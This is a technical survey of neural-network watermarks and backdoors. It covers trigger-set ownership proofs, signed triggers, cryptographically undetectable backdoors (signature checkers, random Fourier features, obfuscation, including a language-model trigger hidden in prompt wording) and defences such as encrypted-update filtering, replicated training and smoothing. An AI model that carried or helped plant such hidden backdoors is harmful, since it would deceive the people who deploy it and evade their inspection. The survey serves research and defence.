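Their evidence for persistence is experimental. A trigger set included from the start of training survived further training better than one added to a finished model. They also added a second trigger set to a watermarked model, as a thief might, and then continued training. The original watermark survived, but the further training erased much of the new one.

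Larger changes did more damage. After Adi and colleagues retrained a 1,000-class ImageNet model for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it gave only 24% of the planned labels, even with its original output layer restored. Trent would reject this model if he tolerated 5% errors, although 24 matches out of 100 are far more than chance would produce with 1,000 classes. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a trigger-based watermark with certified robustness, based on randomized smoothing. Such certificates cover only changes to the weights up to a certain size.

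### How long a private check takes

In 2018, Adi and colleagues left a practical zero-knowledge proof for their protocol as an open problem. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) provides one for a different watermark, embedded in the network's internal activations. The owner's secret consists of trigger inputs, a 32-bit message, and a projection that turns the activations into bits. The proof runs the model on the secret inputs as far as the marked layer, averages the activations, applies the projection, and compares the resulting bits with the message.

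They tested it on two small networks with the watermark in the first layer, using a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory.

| | Digit network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the marked layer | About 401,000 | 864 |
| One-time setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Time to make the proof | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Size of the key for checking it | 16 MB | 35 KB |
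| Time to check the proof | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

Anyone with the verification key can check a proof with little computation. However, a trusted party has to run the setup, and it could forge proofs if it kept the random numbers it used.

The scheme also assumes that the owner is honest. The circuit's public inputs are the model and the permitted error rate, and do not include a commitment to the trigger. A dishonest claimant could study someone else's model, find a projection that extracts a suitable message, and prove in zero knowledge that it works. Preventing this would require the circuit to check that the secret inputs, message and projection open a time-stamped commitment, which would add to the proving time.

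Adi and colleagues' watermark needs a longer calculation because the labels come from the last layer, so the proof must cover the full digit network. That network does about 670,000 multiplications per image. If each multiplication needs one constraint, the basic unit of these circuits, 100 trigger images need 67 million constraints, compared with 2.1 million in the proof above. At the same speed, the proof would take about 24 minutes, plus the time for activation functions and commitments.

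*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) found that proving time and memory grow in proportion to the number of operations, so linear scaling is a reasonable assumption here. The number of weights is a poor guide to either, because a convolutional network uses each weight many times. The number of trigger images also matters, because every input needs its own proof in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), which covers an image network called MobileNet v2.

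Newer systems try to reduce how much they prove or to prove it faster. *ZK-WAGON* (Ramakrishnan, 2025) proves the calculations in only selected layers of an image generator, which saves time but leaves the other layers unchecked. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies its framework to DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model. According to the paper, this is computationally intensive on ordinary processors, but graphics cards should make it several orders of magnitude faster. Proofs about large models are therefore possible, but checking a trigger set would mean repeating the calculation for many inputs.

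### Cheaper checks for generated text and images

A proof doesn't need to run the model if the watermark is in the model's output. In the text watermarks that Duan and colleagues study, a secret key and the preceding words divide the possible next words into groups, and the model slightly favours one group, called green. To detect the watermark, the owner counts the green words in a text. PVMark lets the owner prove in zero knowledge that the count is correct, without revealing the key. The computation required depends on the length of the text, not the size of the language model.

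Duan and colleagues had to adapt the watermarks to make the proofs efficient. They replaced the usual random-number generator with a hash function and chose green words by comparing hashes with a threshold instead of sorting the whole vocabulary. They also used folding, which combines many similar checks into one.

*PP-Mark* (2026) attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each generated image, so anyone can check the image's origin using public data while the producer's key stays secret. These methods can trace a text or an image to its source, but Trent can't use them to determine whether Eva's model is a copy of Alice's.

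### Signed triggers

Publishing the whole detection procedure would be simpler than a zero-knowledge proof, but *DHMark* (2026), which presents a text watermark, warns that public detection isn't enough if the same information lets people forge the watermark. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the public key can verify them but not create them.

Ngo and colleagues use this property in the signature checker that runs beside the classifier. They used 100 images of handwritten digits as triggers for models that classify CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. For each image, they derived a label from a keyed hash and signed the image with Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. With valid signatures, both models gave all 100 planned labels. Without valid signatures, the CIFAR-10 model gave 14% of them and the ImageNet model gave none. Accuracy on ordinary images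 stayed at 92.26% and 80.11% respectively, because the checker doesn't change the classifier.

The auditor receives the trigger images, their labels and their signatures, and can use them to repeat the test but not to sign new images. If the signed images leaked, someone could present them to another judge as their own. The judge could prevent this by choosing new images and asking the claimant to sign them. Alice should also time-stamp her public key, because Eva could add her own checker to a stolen model without any training.

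The auditor also has to get the signature to the model. In the watermark experiments, the signature is a separate input, which an ordinary image service wouldn't accept. Ngo and colleagues' attack hides the signature in the image's pixels instead. Extracting a Dilithium2 signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the picture with ResNet-18. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values, too few to hold a Dilithium2 signature of about 19,000 bits, so it has room only for the shorter signatures of another scheme, Ed25519.

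The security proofs assume that everyone except the owner and the auditor has only black-box access. This assumption conflicts with the paper's own scenario, in which a thief steals the model through malware or an insider and then offers a competing service. Such a thief has the whole model and can delete the checker. Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier's weights, but only if the thief leaves the checker in place. They also acknowledge that a copy trained on the model's answers won't contain the watermark.

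### Two inputs with nearly the same output

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) uses a different kind of secret, which leaves no separate checker to delete. Its networks start with a fixed random layer that compresses the input. The owner generates this layer together with a secret vector z, chosen so that adding z to any input barely changes the output.

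For example, take a layer with one output and weights 0.9, −1.4 and 0.5. Adding z = (1, 1, 1) to an input changes the output by 0.9 − 1.4 + 0.5 = 0, so the inputs (2, 0, 1) and (3, 1, 2) both give 2.3. Such a vector is easy to find for three weights, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove under standard lattice assumptions that, for a large layer, no efficient attacker can find two inputs with outputs this close, even with access to all the weights.

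To prove ownership, the owner reveals z. The verifier runs the model on an all-zero input and on z, and checks that the two outputs are close enough. This takes only two queries, but the verifier needs numerical outputs, not just labels.

Anyone who sees z can repeat the proof, so it works only once. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest turning it into a zero-knowledge proof, which they expect to be practical because the check runs the model on only two inputs. Their theorem covers attempts to forge a proof, but not a thief who removes the watermark by changing the first layer.

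The following table compares what a verifier learns in each scheme.

| Scheme | What the verifier learns | What stays secret | Access to the suspected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues, basic version | The whole trigger set | Nothing | Answers |
| Adi and colleagues, several trigger sets | One set per dispute | The unused sets | Answers |
| Adi and colleagues, zero-knowledge version | The opened pairs, and that the model passes | The pairs used in the watermark | Weights |
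| Sheybani and colleagues | That the model passes, and possibly which layer carries the watermark | Trigger inputs, message and projection | Weights |
| Duan and colleagues | That a text carries the watermark | The key | None, only the text |
| Ngo and colleagues | Trigger images, labels and signatures | The signing key | Answers, with a way to submit signatures |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, direct version | The vector z | Nothing | Two numerical outputs |
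| Bogdanov and colleagues, with a zero-knowledge proof | That the owner knows a suitable vector | The vector z | Weights |

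## Whether the trigger stays hidden once the model is decrypted

Once Eva or a buyer has the readable model, encryption no longer protects the trigger. Only a property of the model itself could still hide it.

The theorems on this question concern models built around a cryptographic secret. They don't cover triggers that a network learns from examples, such as the lit pixel or Alice's patches of noise. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that such triggers can be undetectable, because spectral methods can find the traces that altered training examples leave in a network's internal activations. Those methods need the training data, and Eva doesn't have Alice's share of it, but that doesn't prove she couldn't detect the trigger without it.

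### Signatures that anyone can check

A digital signature scheme has three algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key and a public verification key, Sign uses the secret key to compute a signature for a message, and Verify uses the public key to check whether a signature is valid for a message.

A scheme that Leslie Lamport published in 1979 shows how a signature can be easy to check but hard to forge. To sign a three-bit message, Alice picks six long random numbers, one for each possible value of each bit. She publishes their hashes as her public key. To sign 101, she reveals the number for 1 in the first position, for 0 in the second and for 1 in the third. Anyone can hash these three numbers and compare the results with the public key. To sign 100, a forger would have to reverse a hash to find the number for 0 in the third position, which Alice hasn't revealed.

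Lamport's keys work for one message only. If Alice also signed 110, anyone could use the numbers she had revealed to sign 100 and 111. Later schemes allow many signatures per key and still need only a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Valid message-signature pairs are therefore extremely rare among possible inputs. If each of Lamport's numbers has 128 bits, three numbers chosen at random form a valid signature about once in 2³⁸⁴ attempts.

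### What the signature checker hides

Goldwasser and colleagues use this rarity to prove that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure can be given a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The backdoor is the signature checker described earlier, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.

The proof shows how to use a successful tester to forge signatures. Suppose a tester makes a million queries and distinguishes the backdoored model from the original with advantage 0.01. The two models give identical answers until the tester submits an input with a valid signature, so it must submit one in at least 1% of its runs. Anyone who sees the queries can check them with the public key and find that input, which contains a forged signature. A secure signature scheme allows forgeries only with negligible probability, so the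 tester's advantage must also be negligible.

Non-replicability follows in the same way. Signature schemes must resist forgers who have already seen signatures on messages of their choice, and someone who collects triggered inputs is in that position.

Eva can still find the checker by reading the model, although she can't make triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the check for certain lattice-based signatures fits into a network four layers deep, so adding it needn't make a deep model deeper. They don't claim that this makes the backdoor undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

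### A secret in random weights

Their white-box result applies to a method called random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights are drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Each hidden unit computes a score from the input and takes the cosine of 2π times that score. Training adjusts only the output weights, which combine the cosines into an answer.

The backdoor works because adding a whole number to a score leaves cos(2π × score) unchanged, while adding a half reverses its sign. The trainer draws the hidden weights so that adding a secret vector, the key, to any input changes every score by nearly a whole number plus a half.

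Take two hidden units with scores 0.1 and 0.3 and output weights 2 and 1. The output is

2 cos(2π × 0.1) + cos(2π × 0.3) = 1.62 − 0.31 = 1.31.

If the key adds 1.5 to the first score and subtracts 0.5 from the second, the output becomes

2 cos(2π × 1.6) + cos(2π × (−0.2)) = −1.62 + 0.31 = −1.31,

and the answer flips. This works whatever the output weights are, so the theorem holds for every way of training them, including methods designed to resist hostile inputs. The key changes few of the input's d numbers, on the order of d^ε, where the trainer can choose any ε above zero.

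A tester who knew the key could expose the backdoor immediately, because the hidden weights fall into thin, evenly spaced layers along the key's direction, called Gaussian pancakes. Finding those layers without knowing the direction is a version of the continuous learning-with-errors problem. Researchers have proved that an efficient method for this problem would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard in the worst case. If those lattice problems are hard, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data.

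The trainer tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would therefore not rule out the backdoor, unless it also covered how the trainer drew those numbers.

### What the random-feature result leaves exposed

A single triggered input can reveal the key, because the trigger is always the same vector. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that a bank's stored loan applications might also show the same change across many otherwise unrelated applications, which could reveal a backdoor hidden in the weights.

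Bogdanov and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that are stronger than those found with the key. The theorem proves that the backdoor is hidden, but it doesn't show that the key gives its holder any special power. An owner who used such a trigger as a watermark would have to show more than one altered input that changes the answer.

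Collins and colleagues built the random-feature construction with ordinary numerical software. In their main test, each input had 64 numbers, and the key changed 10 of them. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The real key flipped 87% of answers, while a random key flipped 49%, about what chance would give. With thinner pancakes, the real key flipped 99.8%.

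None of six comparisons between backdoored and clean models found a significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models to rule out that their tests were too weak to detect anything. But this comparison only shows that the tests don't raise false alarms. To show that the tests can detect a backdoor, they would have to try them on one known to be detectable. They also say that the sizes they used, at most 128 input numbers, may be too small for the lattice assumption to mean anything. The experiment therefore confirms that the mechanism works, but the argument that the trigger stays hidden still depends on the theorem.

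Goldwasser and colleagues give a second white-box construction, for networks with one random hidden layer and ReLU activations. It relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the task of telling pure Gaussian noise from noise that varies slightly more along one secret direction involving only a few coordinates. The guarantee is weaker than for random Fourier features, because the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero but need not be negligible.

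### Obfuscation

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but its code is very hard to understand. It therefore seems like a way to make a single backdoor both invisible and hard to copy.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) guarantees only that if two circuits have equal size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them was obfuscated. For example, "a and (b or c)" always gives the same result as "(a and b) or (a and c)". If the shorter version is padded to the size of the longer one and one of the two is obfuscated, no efficient observer can tell which one the programmer wrote.

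Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) guarantees that two obfuscated programs can't be told apart only if the programs give the same output on every input. A clean model and a model with a signature checker give different outputs on signed inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, even though nobody without the key can find such an input. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore judged in 2022 that iO, applied naively, isn't strong enough for white-box undetectability.

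Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, found a way around this. They add a lock to the model, which opens if the input contains a seed that a pseudorandom generator stretches into a particular string r stored in the model. In outline, the proof compares three obfuscated models:

1. The first is the clean model.
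2. The second has a lock with a truly random r. If seeds have 128 bits and strings have 256, at most one string in 2¹²⁸ has a seed, so almost certainly nothing opens the lock. The model then computes the same function as the clean one, and iO makes the two indistinguishable.
3. The third has a lock whose r the trainer generated from a secret seed. This lock opens. Anyone who could tell this model from the second could tell the generator's output from random bits, which a secure generator rules out.

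Therefore, no efficient tester can tell the first model from the third, although they compute different functions. Kalavasis and colleagues explain that an arbitrary hard logic puzzle couldn't replace the generator, because such puzzles may be hard only in the worst case and the proof needs randomly drawn instances to be hard.

The seed alone would be easy to reuse, so the model also requires a valid signature on the rest of the input. The resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, assuming iO and one-way functions exist. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models by hiding the secret in the wording of a prompt.

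The theorem assumes that honest trainers obfuscate their models too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reason to, since obfuscation protects trade secrets and training data. But if other suppliers deliver ordinary networks, a bank that receives an obfuscated one can tell that it is unusual. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore call the obfuscated honest models contrived.

The other objection is that existing iO constructions are extremely inefficient, although cryptographers have shown how to build them from well-founded assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as "far from practical", and Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) agree in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical" and suggest looking for versions that use heuristic obfuscation, which would lack the same proof.

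Even efficient obfuscation would do little to help Alice in federated learning, because someone has to obfuscate the model before Eva sees it, and Eva receives a readable copy in every round.

### A secret vector in a compressing layer

Bogdanov and colleagues' ownership scheme uses a secret vector z that barely changes the output of the first layer. The scheme needs no obfuscation, and its undetectability is statistical, meaning it holds against testers with unlimited computing power.

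This is possible because clean layers also contain such vectors. For example, there are about a million ways to put a plus or minus sign in front of each of 20 random weights, and the sum closest to zero is typically only about 0.00001 away. A computer can try a million patterns, but for a large layer with many outputs, finding a comparable pattern would mean solving hard lattice problems. The owner avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing weights to fit it. Knowing such a vector is therefore unusual, but its existence proves nothing about the layer.

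Bogdanov and colleagues prove this for networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer has random Gaussian weights that never change, and it compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
- The later layers stretch or shrink the distance between any two signals only within fixed limits. Otherwise, an outsider might find matching outputs there without knowing z.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

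A tester can detect the backdoor slightly better than chance by adding up the squares of all the first-layer weights, because fitting the weights to z makes this sum slightly smaller on average. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the average falls from about 1,000,000 to 999,900. The sum normally varies by about 1,400 from one layer to another, so the tester would be right about 51.4% of the time instead of 50%.

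In general, the best possible advantage is on the order of √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This is small when the layer compresses strongly, but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The owner's power to produce matching outputs grows much faster, roughly as 2^(n/m), although the later layers reduce it.

Unlike the triggers discussed so far, z doesn't let its owner force a chosen label. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary ten-class classifiers, because their last layers reduce many numbers to ten scores and so move some signals that were far apart close together.

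For their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of features. A simple classifier using those features was about 89% accurate. The first layer compressed 784 numbers to 256, which is too little for the theorem's formula, ignoring constants, to guarantee the owner any advantage over outsiders. If the weights fit z tightly, the sum-of-squares test would be right about 58% of the time.

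A separate experiment tested how hard it is to find a vector like z. In layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted vector produced outputs hundreds of millions of times smaller than those of the best vector found by three search methods. The statistical theorem's guarantee of hiding does not extend to a planted vector with outputs this small. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss it, but they leave the question open.

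These results suggest a way for Alice to hide such a secret from Carol without encrypting it. Alice could generate the first layer herself and send it in readable form, and Carol could train the later layers on ordinary data. Carol would see every weight but couldn't find z, for the same reason Eva couldn't. Encryption would still have to protect the customers' data, and the network would have to meet the three conditions.

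### Modern image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the sparse-PCA construction to the networks people use in practice. This is difficult because the original proof compares backdoored weights with fresh Gaussian noise. Nobody can describe exactly how training changes weights, so clean trained weights have no known distribution to use in that comparison.

Choudhary and colleagues start from a trained classifier and define the clean reference as the same classifier with Gaussian noise added to some of its weights. The backdoored version has this noise plus a faint signal along a secret direction. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient tester can reliably tell the two apart, even with access to all the weights.

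Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the noisy reference isn't a naturally trained model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the noise leaves the classifier's answers unchanged if its decisions have enough margin. A detector that rejected the noisy version would be rejecting a clean model.

That is a fair reply if the question is whether a tester can prove that a backdoor exists. But a cautious buyer may refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights, even without proof. As with obfuscation, the backdoor blends in only if honest suppliers treat their models the same way. The backdoor also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could notice a loss at the upper end of that range.

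Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction inside the network that already separates two classes, without adding such noise to hide the change. They argue that the change looks like something the network could have learned. They tested the idea on ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, two common image classifiers.

Eggen and colleagues also concede that the 2022 proof doesn't carry over. It requires Gaussian weights and a randomly chosen direction, but trained weights aren't Gaussian, and an inspector could estimate the direction from the classes it separates. They therefore only conjecture that detection is infeasible, and only for an inspector who has no clean model to compare with. Eva might have a clean model if Alice altered the model after the last round, because Eva could have saved the earlier versions.

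The backdoor worked in their experiments, but how much it added varied. The backdoored models gave altered images the intended wrong label in 85% to 100% of cases. In one test, the same images fooled the clean model 96% of the time, so the backdoor added little. In another, they fooled the backdoored model 89% of the time and never fooled the clean one. Several standard defences could not remove the backdoor without ruining the model. This shows resistance only to those defences, whereas the theorems cover every efficient test.

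| Result | Assumption | Models covered | What the inspector sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | One-way functions exist | Any classifier | Answers to queries | The backdoor's presence; even a reader of the weights can't make triggered inputs |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | One random hidden layer with cosines | All weights and the training data | The backdoor's presence, and the key until someone sees it used |
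| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU networks | Sparse PCA is hard | One random hidden layer with ReLU | All weights and the training data | The backdoor's presence, up to a small advantage |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | iO and one-way functions exist | Networks whose honest versions are also obfuscated | All weights of the obfuscated network | The backdoor's presence and how to make new triggered inputs |
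| Bogdanov and colleagues | None for the backdoor's presence; hard lattice problems for the vector | Networks that meet the three conditions | All weights | The backdoor's presence, up to about √(m/n), and the vector z |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA is hard | Trained image classifiers with added noise | All weights | The difference from a clean model with the same kind of noise |
| Eggen and colleagues | An unproven conjecture about trained weights | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer | All weights, but no clean copy | The backdoor's presence, if the conjecture holds |

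## What a trainer can do without seeing the trigger

A party that can't find a trigger in the data or the weights can still try to keep it out of the model, weaken it, or recognise the input that activates it. Carol has good reason to try. Alice's watermark may be harmless, but any client could use the same encryption to hide a trigger that harms users, and Carol's server would average that client's update into the model like any other.

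### Filtering encrypted updates

A server that can read its clients' updates can discard those that differ most from the rest. Under encryption this is slow, because it usually involves sorting, which takes many comparisons. It can also fail if most clients are attackers or if honest clients have very different data. *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates* (Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small classifier that the server trains in advance and runs on each encrypted update.

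The server makes its own training examples for this classifier. It trains models on separate, readable data, and after each pass it computes an honest version of the next update and one that contains a trigger. Bendoukha and colleagues did this for 25 training runs of 50 passes each. They gave every run a new trigger of random size, position and target label, so training the classifier doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger.

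The server then handles each client's encrypted model as follows:

1. It subtracts the previous model to get the change in one layer. For triggers, this is the first convolutional layer.
2. It multiplies that change by a fixed matrix, which reduces it to eight numbers.
3. It computes a weighted sum of the eight numbers, which should be positive for an honest update and negative for a malicious one.
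4. It turns the sum into a weight between 0 and 1 with a steep sigmoid function, approximated by a polynomial of degree 32.
5. It multiplies the client's model by this weight, adds up the results for all clients, and divides by the total weight.

In the two-weight model, Alice's triggered update was (−0.12, −0.12) and Eva's ordinary one was (0.08, 0). Suppose the filter computes 100 × (0.06 + the update's second number). Alice's result is −6 and Eva's is 6, so the sigmoid gives them weights of about 0.0025 and 0.9975. The combined update is (0.0795, −0.0003), compared with (−0.02, −0.06) without the filter, so the filter has almost removed the trigger.

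CKKS can't divide, so the server approximates 1/S, where S is the total weight. It starts with the guess x = 4 − 4S and replaces x with x(2 − Sx) twice. For S = 0.6, the guesses are 1.6, 1.664 and 1.6667, and the last is correct to four decimal places. The relative error after both steps is (1 − 2S)⁸. This is tiny when about half the clients are attackers, as in the experiments, but at S = 0.9 the result is 17% too small. At S = 1, the first guess is 0 and never changes, so if all clients were honest and the filter worked perfectly, the formula as printed would multiply the whole model by zero. A different starting guess would avoid this.

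Bendoukha and colleagues built filters for four kinds of misbehaviour and timed them on a laptop processor. The F1 score in the table accounts for both kinds of mistake, accepting a malicious update and rejecting an honest one, and is 100% if the filter makes neither.

| Misbehaviour | F1 score | Filter | Filter and averaging | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a trigger | 90.3% | 6.77 s | 8.34 s | 22.87 s |
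| Reversing the gradient | 94.1% | 6.35 s | 8.36 s | 24.12 s |
| Flipping labels | 91.5% | 24.38 s | 26.07 s | 32.67 s |
| Shuffling labels | 89.2% | 7.11 s | 8.95 s | 25.03 s |

The averaging times don't include bootstrapping, which the server can do while the clients train.

To test the trigger filter, Bendoukha and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier with ten clients, five of them attackers. The attackers put a small square on 90% of their images and labelled those images "End of speed limit". Without the filter, the model gave that label to nearly every image with the square, and its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by about 15%. With the filter, the attack worked on fewer than 25% of such images, and accuracy on ordinary signs was within about 5% of the accuracy in a run without attackers.

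These conditions favour the filter. An attacker who put the square on fewer images would probably leave a fainter trace, and the server's training examples came from the same collection of traffic signs. Attackers are probably also rarer in practice. If the filter misjudged 10% of updates and only one client in 100 was an attacker, it would suppress about ten honest clients for each attacker.

The filter could also suppress Alice's watermark, since it can't distinguish a benign trigger from a harmful one. The weights are encrypted, so Carol wouldn't know that her server had rejected Alice's update.

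A scaled update like Alice's could also receive a weight far above 1 or below 0. The polynomial approximates the sigmoid only within a limited range, such as −15 to 15, and an update 100 times the normal size might fall outside it. Bendoukha and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that updates have bounded size, and they suggest that the server clip larger ones, but clipping a ciphertext requires another approximate comparison.

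### Hiring several trainers

In the bank's case, the trainer is the suspect, and the bank can compare the trainer's work with that of other trainers. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, divide the training into short stretches, each with a fixed number of steps. One provider does all the stretches. For some of them, chosen at random, the client also sends the same starting weights and instructions to other providers, then measures how far apart the returned models are.

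Honest providers return slightly different models because training involves randomness, such as the order of the data. These differences stay small when each stretch of training is short. A provider that also trains in a trigger has to move the weights in an additional direction, so its model should lie outside the cluster of honest providers' models.

The share of stretches that the client repeats determines how much extra work it does and how likely it is to catch a cheating provider. Suppose it repeats one stretch in ten, and every comparison exposes a provider that cheated on that stretch. A provider that cheats on 50 stretches then escapes about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), while one that needs to cheat on only two escapes 81% of the time (0.9²).

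When half the providers were malicious and each used a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It also worked with as few as three providers. The client needs little computing power and doesn't have to guess what a trigger looks like. By contrast, Jia and colleagues evaded Neural Cleanse, a well-known method that searches a finished model for small triggers, just by lowering the learning rate on the triggered data.

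The method assumes that some providers are honest and that the malicious ones neither collude nor use identical backdoors. Two providers that planted the same trigger could return similar models and look like an honest pair. The method also can't catch a trigger that is already in the client's data, because honest providers would all train it into their models.

### Proving that the training was honest

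A client with only one provider could demand a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. To rule out the random-feature backdoor, the client would also need assurance about the random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to provide it:

- The client chooses the random numbers and sends them to the trainer with the data.
- The trainer proves that it drew the numbers from the right distribution.
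- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together.

Servers can generate random numbers together using commitments. For example, two servers each commit to a number between 0 and 99, open the commitments, and add the numbers modulo 100. If they chose 63 and 58, the result is 21. The result is random as long as one of them chose at random, and the commitments prevent either from waiting to see the other's number. The trainer can then expand a seed generated this way into all the random numbers it needs.

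Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The client must also specify the algorithm, which a bank that hires a provider for its expertise may be unable to do. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open. In federated learning, clients could also prove that they computed their updates correctly, but Bendoukha and colleagues point out that a client who trains correctly on poisoned data can still produce a valid proof.

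### Averaging over noisy inputs

A bank that already has a suspect model can try to neutralise any trigger by averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input. This is called randomized smoothing. Let h be the delivered model, with outputs between −1 and 1, and let the input x consist of d numbers. The bank replaces h(x) with

h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t),

where t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two properties:

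- **Stability:** for any two inputs x and y, |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖.
- **Accuracy:** the average error of h̃ exceeds that of h by at most 2Lσ√d. This assumes that the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance and that inputs are spread evenly over some region.

Stability holds for every h, including one built by an attacker. Both h̃(x) and h̃(y) are averages of the same values of h, weighted by bell curves centred on x and y respectively. Since h stays between −1 and 1, the averages can differ by at most the area between the curves, which is small if x and y are close compared with σ. The printed proof omits a cross term in one step, but the standard formula for overlapping Gaussians gives the result with a smaller constant, about 0.8 instead of e√2 ≈ 3.84.

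The accuracy bound follows from the size of the noise. The noise typically has length about σ√d, and noise of that length can change the true function by at most about Lσ√d. The factor of 2 allows for inputs near the edge of the region.

In the digit classifier example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1, lighting the pixel moves the image a distance of 1. Even with the better constant, the bank needs σ to be at least 0.8 to guarantee that this changes a smoothed output by at most 1, which is half its range. The noise in every pixel would then be nearly as large as the difference between black and white, and a network trained on clean digits might be unable to read the noisy ones. The bank can measure the loss of accuracy on test images, and the stability guarantee holds however large that loss is.

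The bank can only estimate the average, but the number of noisy copies it needs doesn't depend on the size of the image. With 99% probability, about 1,060 copies bring the estimate within 0.1 of the true average, and about 106,000 bring it within 0.01.

A server can also smooth inputs that it can't read by adding noise to a ciphertext and averaging the encrypted outputs. This requires the network's scores to stay within a fixed range. *DuetFHE* classified two encrypted images in 0.65 seconds. At that speed, classifying 1,060 noisy copies of an image would take nearly six minutes.

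Smoothing works only if the bank can choose σ well above the size of the trigger's change to the input. A trainer that knows σ can design a trigger that makes larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the trainer could also protect the signatures in their black-box backdoor with an error-correcting code, so that they can still be verified after the bank adds noise. The bank could add more noise, but too much would make the model useless on ordinary inputs as well.

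### Correcting answers without finding the trigger

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) studies how to remove a backdoor's effect without first detecting it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of this problem. In local mitigation, the defender receives one input and must label it by querying the suspect model, and these labels must be accurate on average. In global mitigation, the defender must produce an entire clean model.

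The 2024 work gives efficient methods for local mitigation of functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. It also covers global mitigation of Fourier-heavy functions, which are mostly determined by a few strong components when written as a sum of simple waves.

A standard technique from the theory of self-correcting programs makes linear functions easy to repair, even when the defender doesn't know which inputs are triggers. Suppose a clean model computes f(x) = 3x modulo 97, but a backdoor makes it return 0 at x = 10. The defender picks a random number, say 50, and asks for the values at 60 and 50. The model returns 83 and 53, and their difference is 30, the correct answer for 10. Each query by itself is uniformly random, so if a fraction ε of inputs give wrong answers, the repaired answer is wrong with probability at most 2ε.

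This works because a linear function's value at one input follows from its values at other inputs. A deep image classifier has no such simple rule, so these results don't give Eva a general way to remove Alice's watermark.

### Checking inputs when they arrive

A defender who can run the readable model can also check each input as it arrives. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026) look for neurons that are nearly inactive on clean inputs but respond strongly to a trigger. They measure normal activity on a small clean dataset, set thresholds for each class, and reject predictions when activity exceeds those thresholds. The check works on the combined model, so nobody has to inspect the encrypted updates.

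In the paper's experiments, the attack worked 99% of the time without the defence, and the defence detected every poisoned image. But the abstract doesn't give the number of clean images that the thresholds reject, and a detector that rejected every image would also detect every poisoned one. In Alice's project, the clients would have to run this check, because Carol's server can't read the model.

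Christiano and colleagues define a game to determine when any such check can succeed. The models in the game output 0 or 1 and belong to a known class F, such as all networks of a certain design.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
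4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*.
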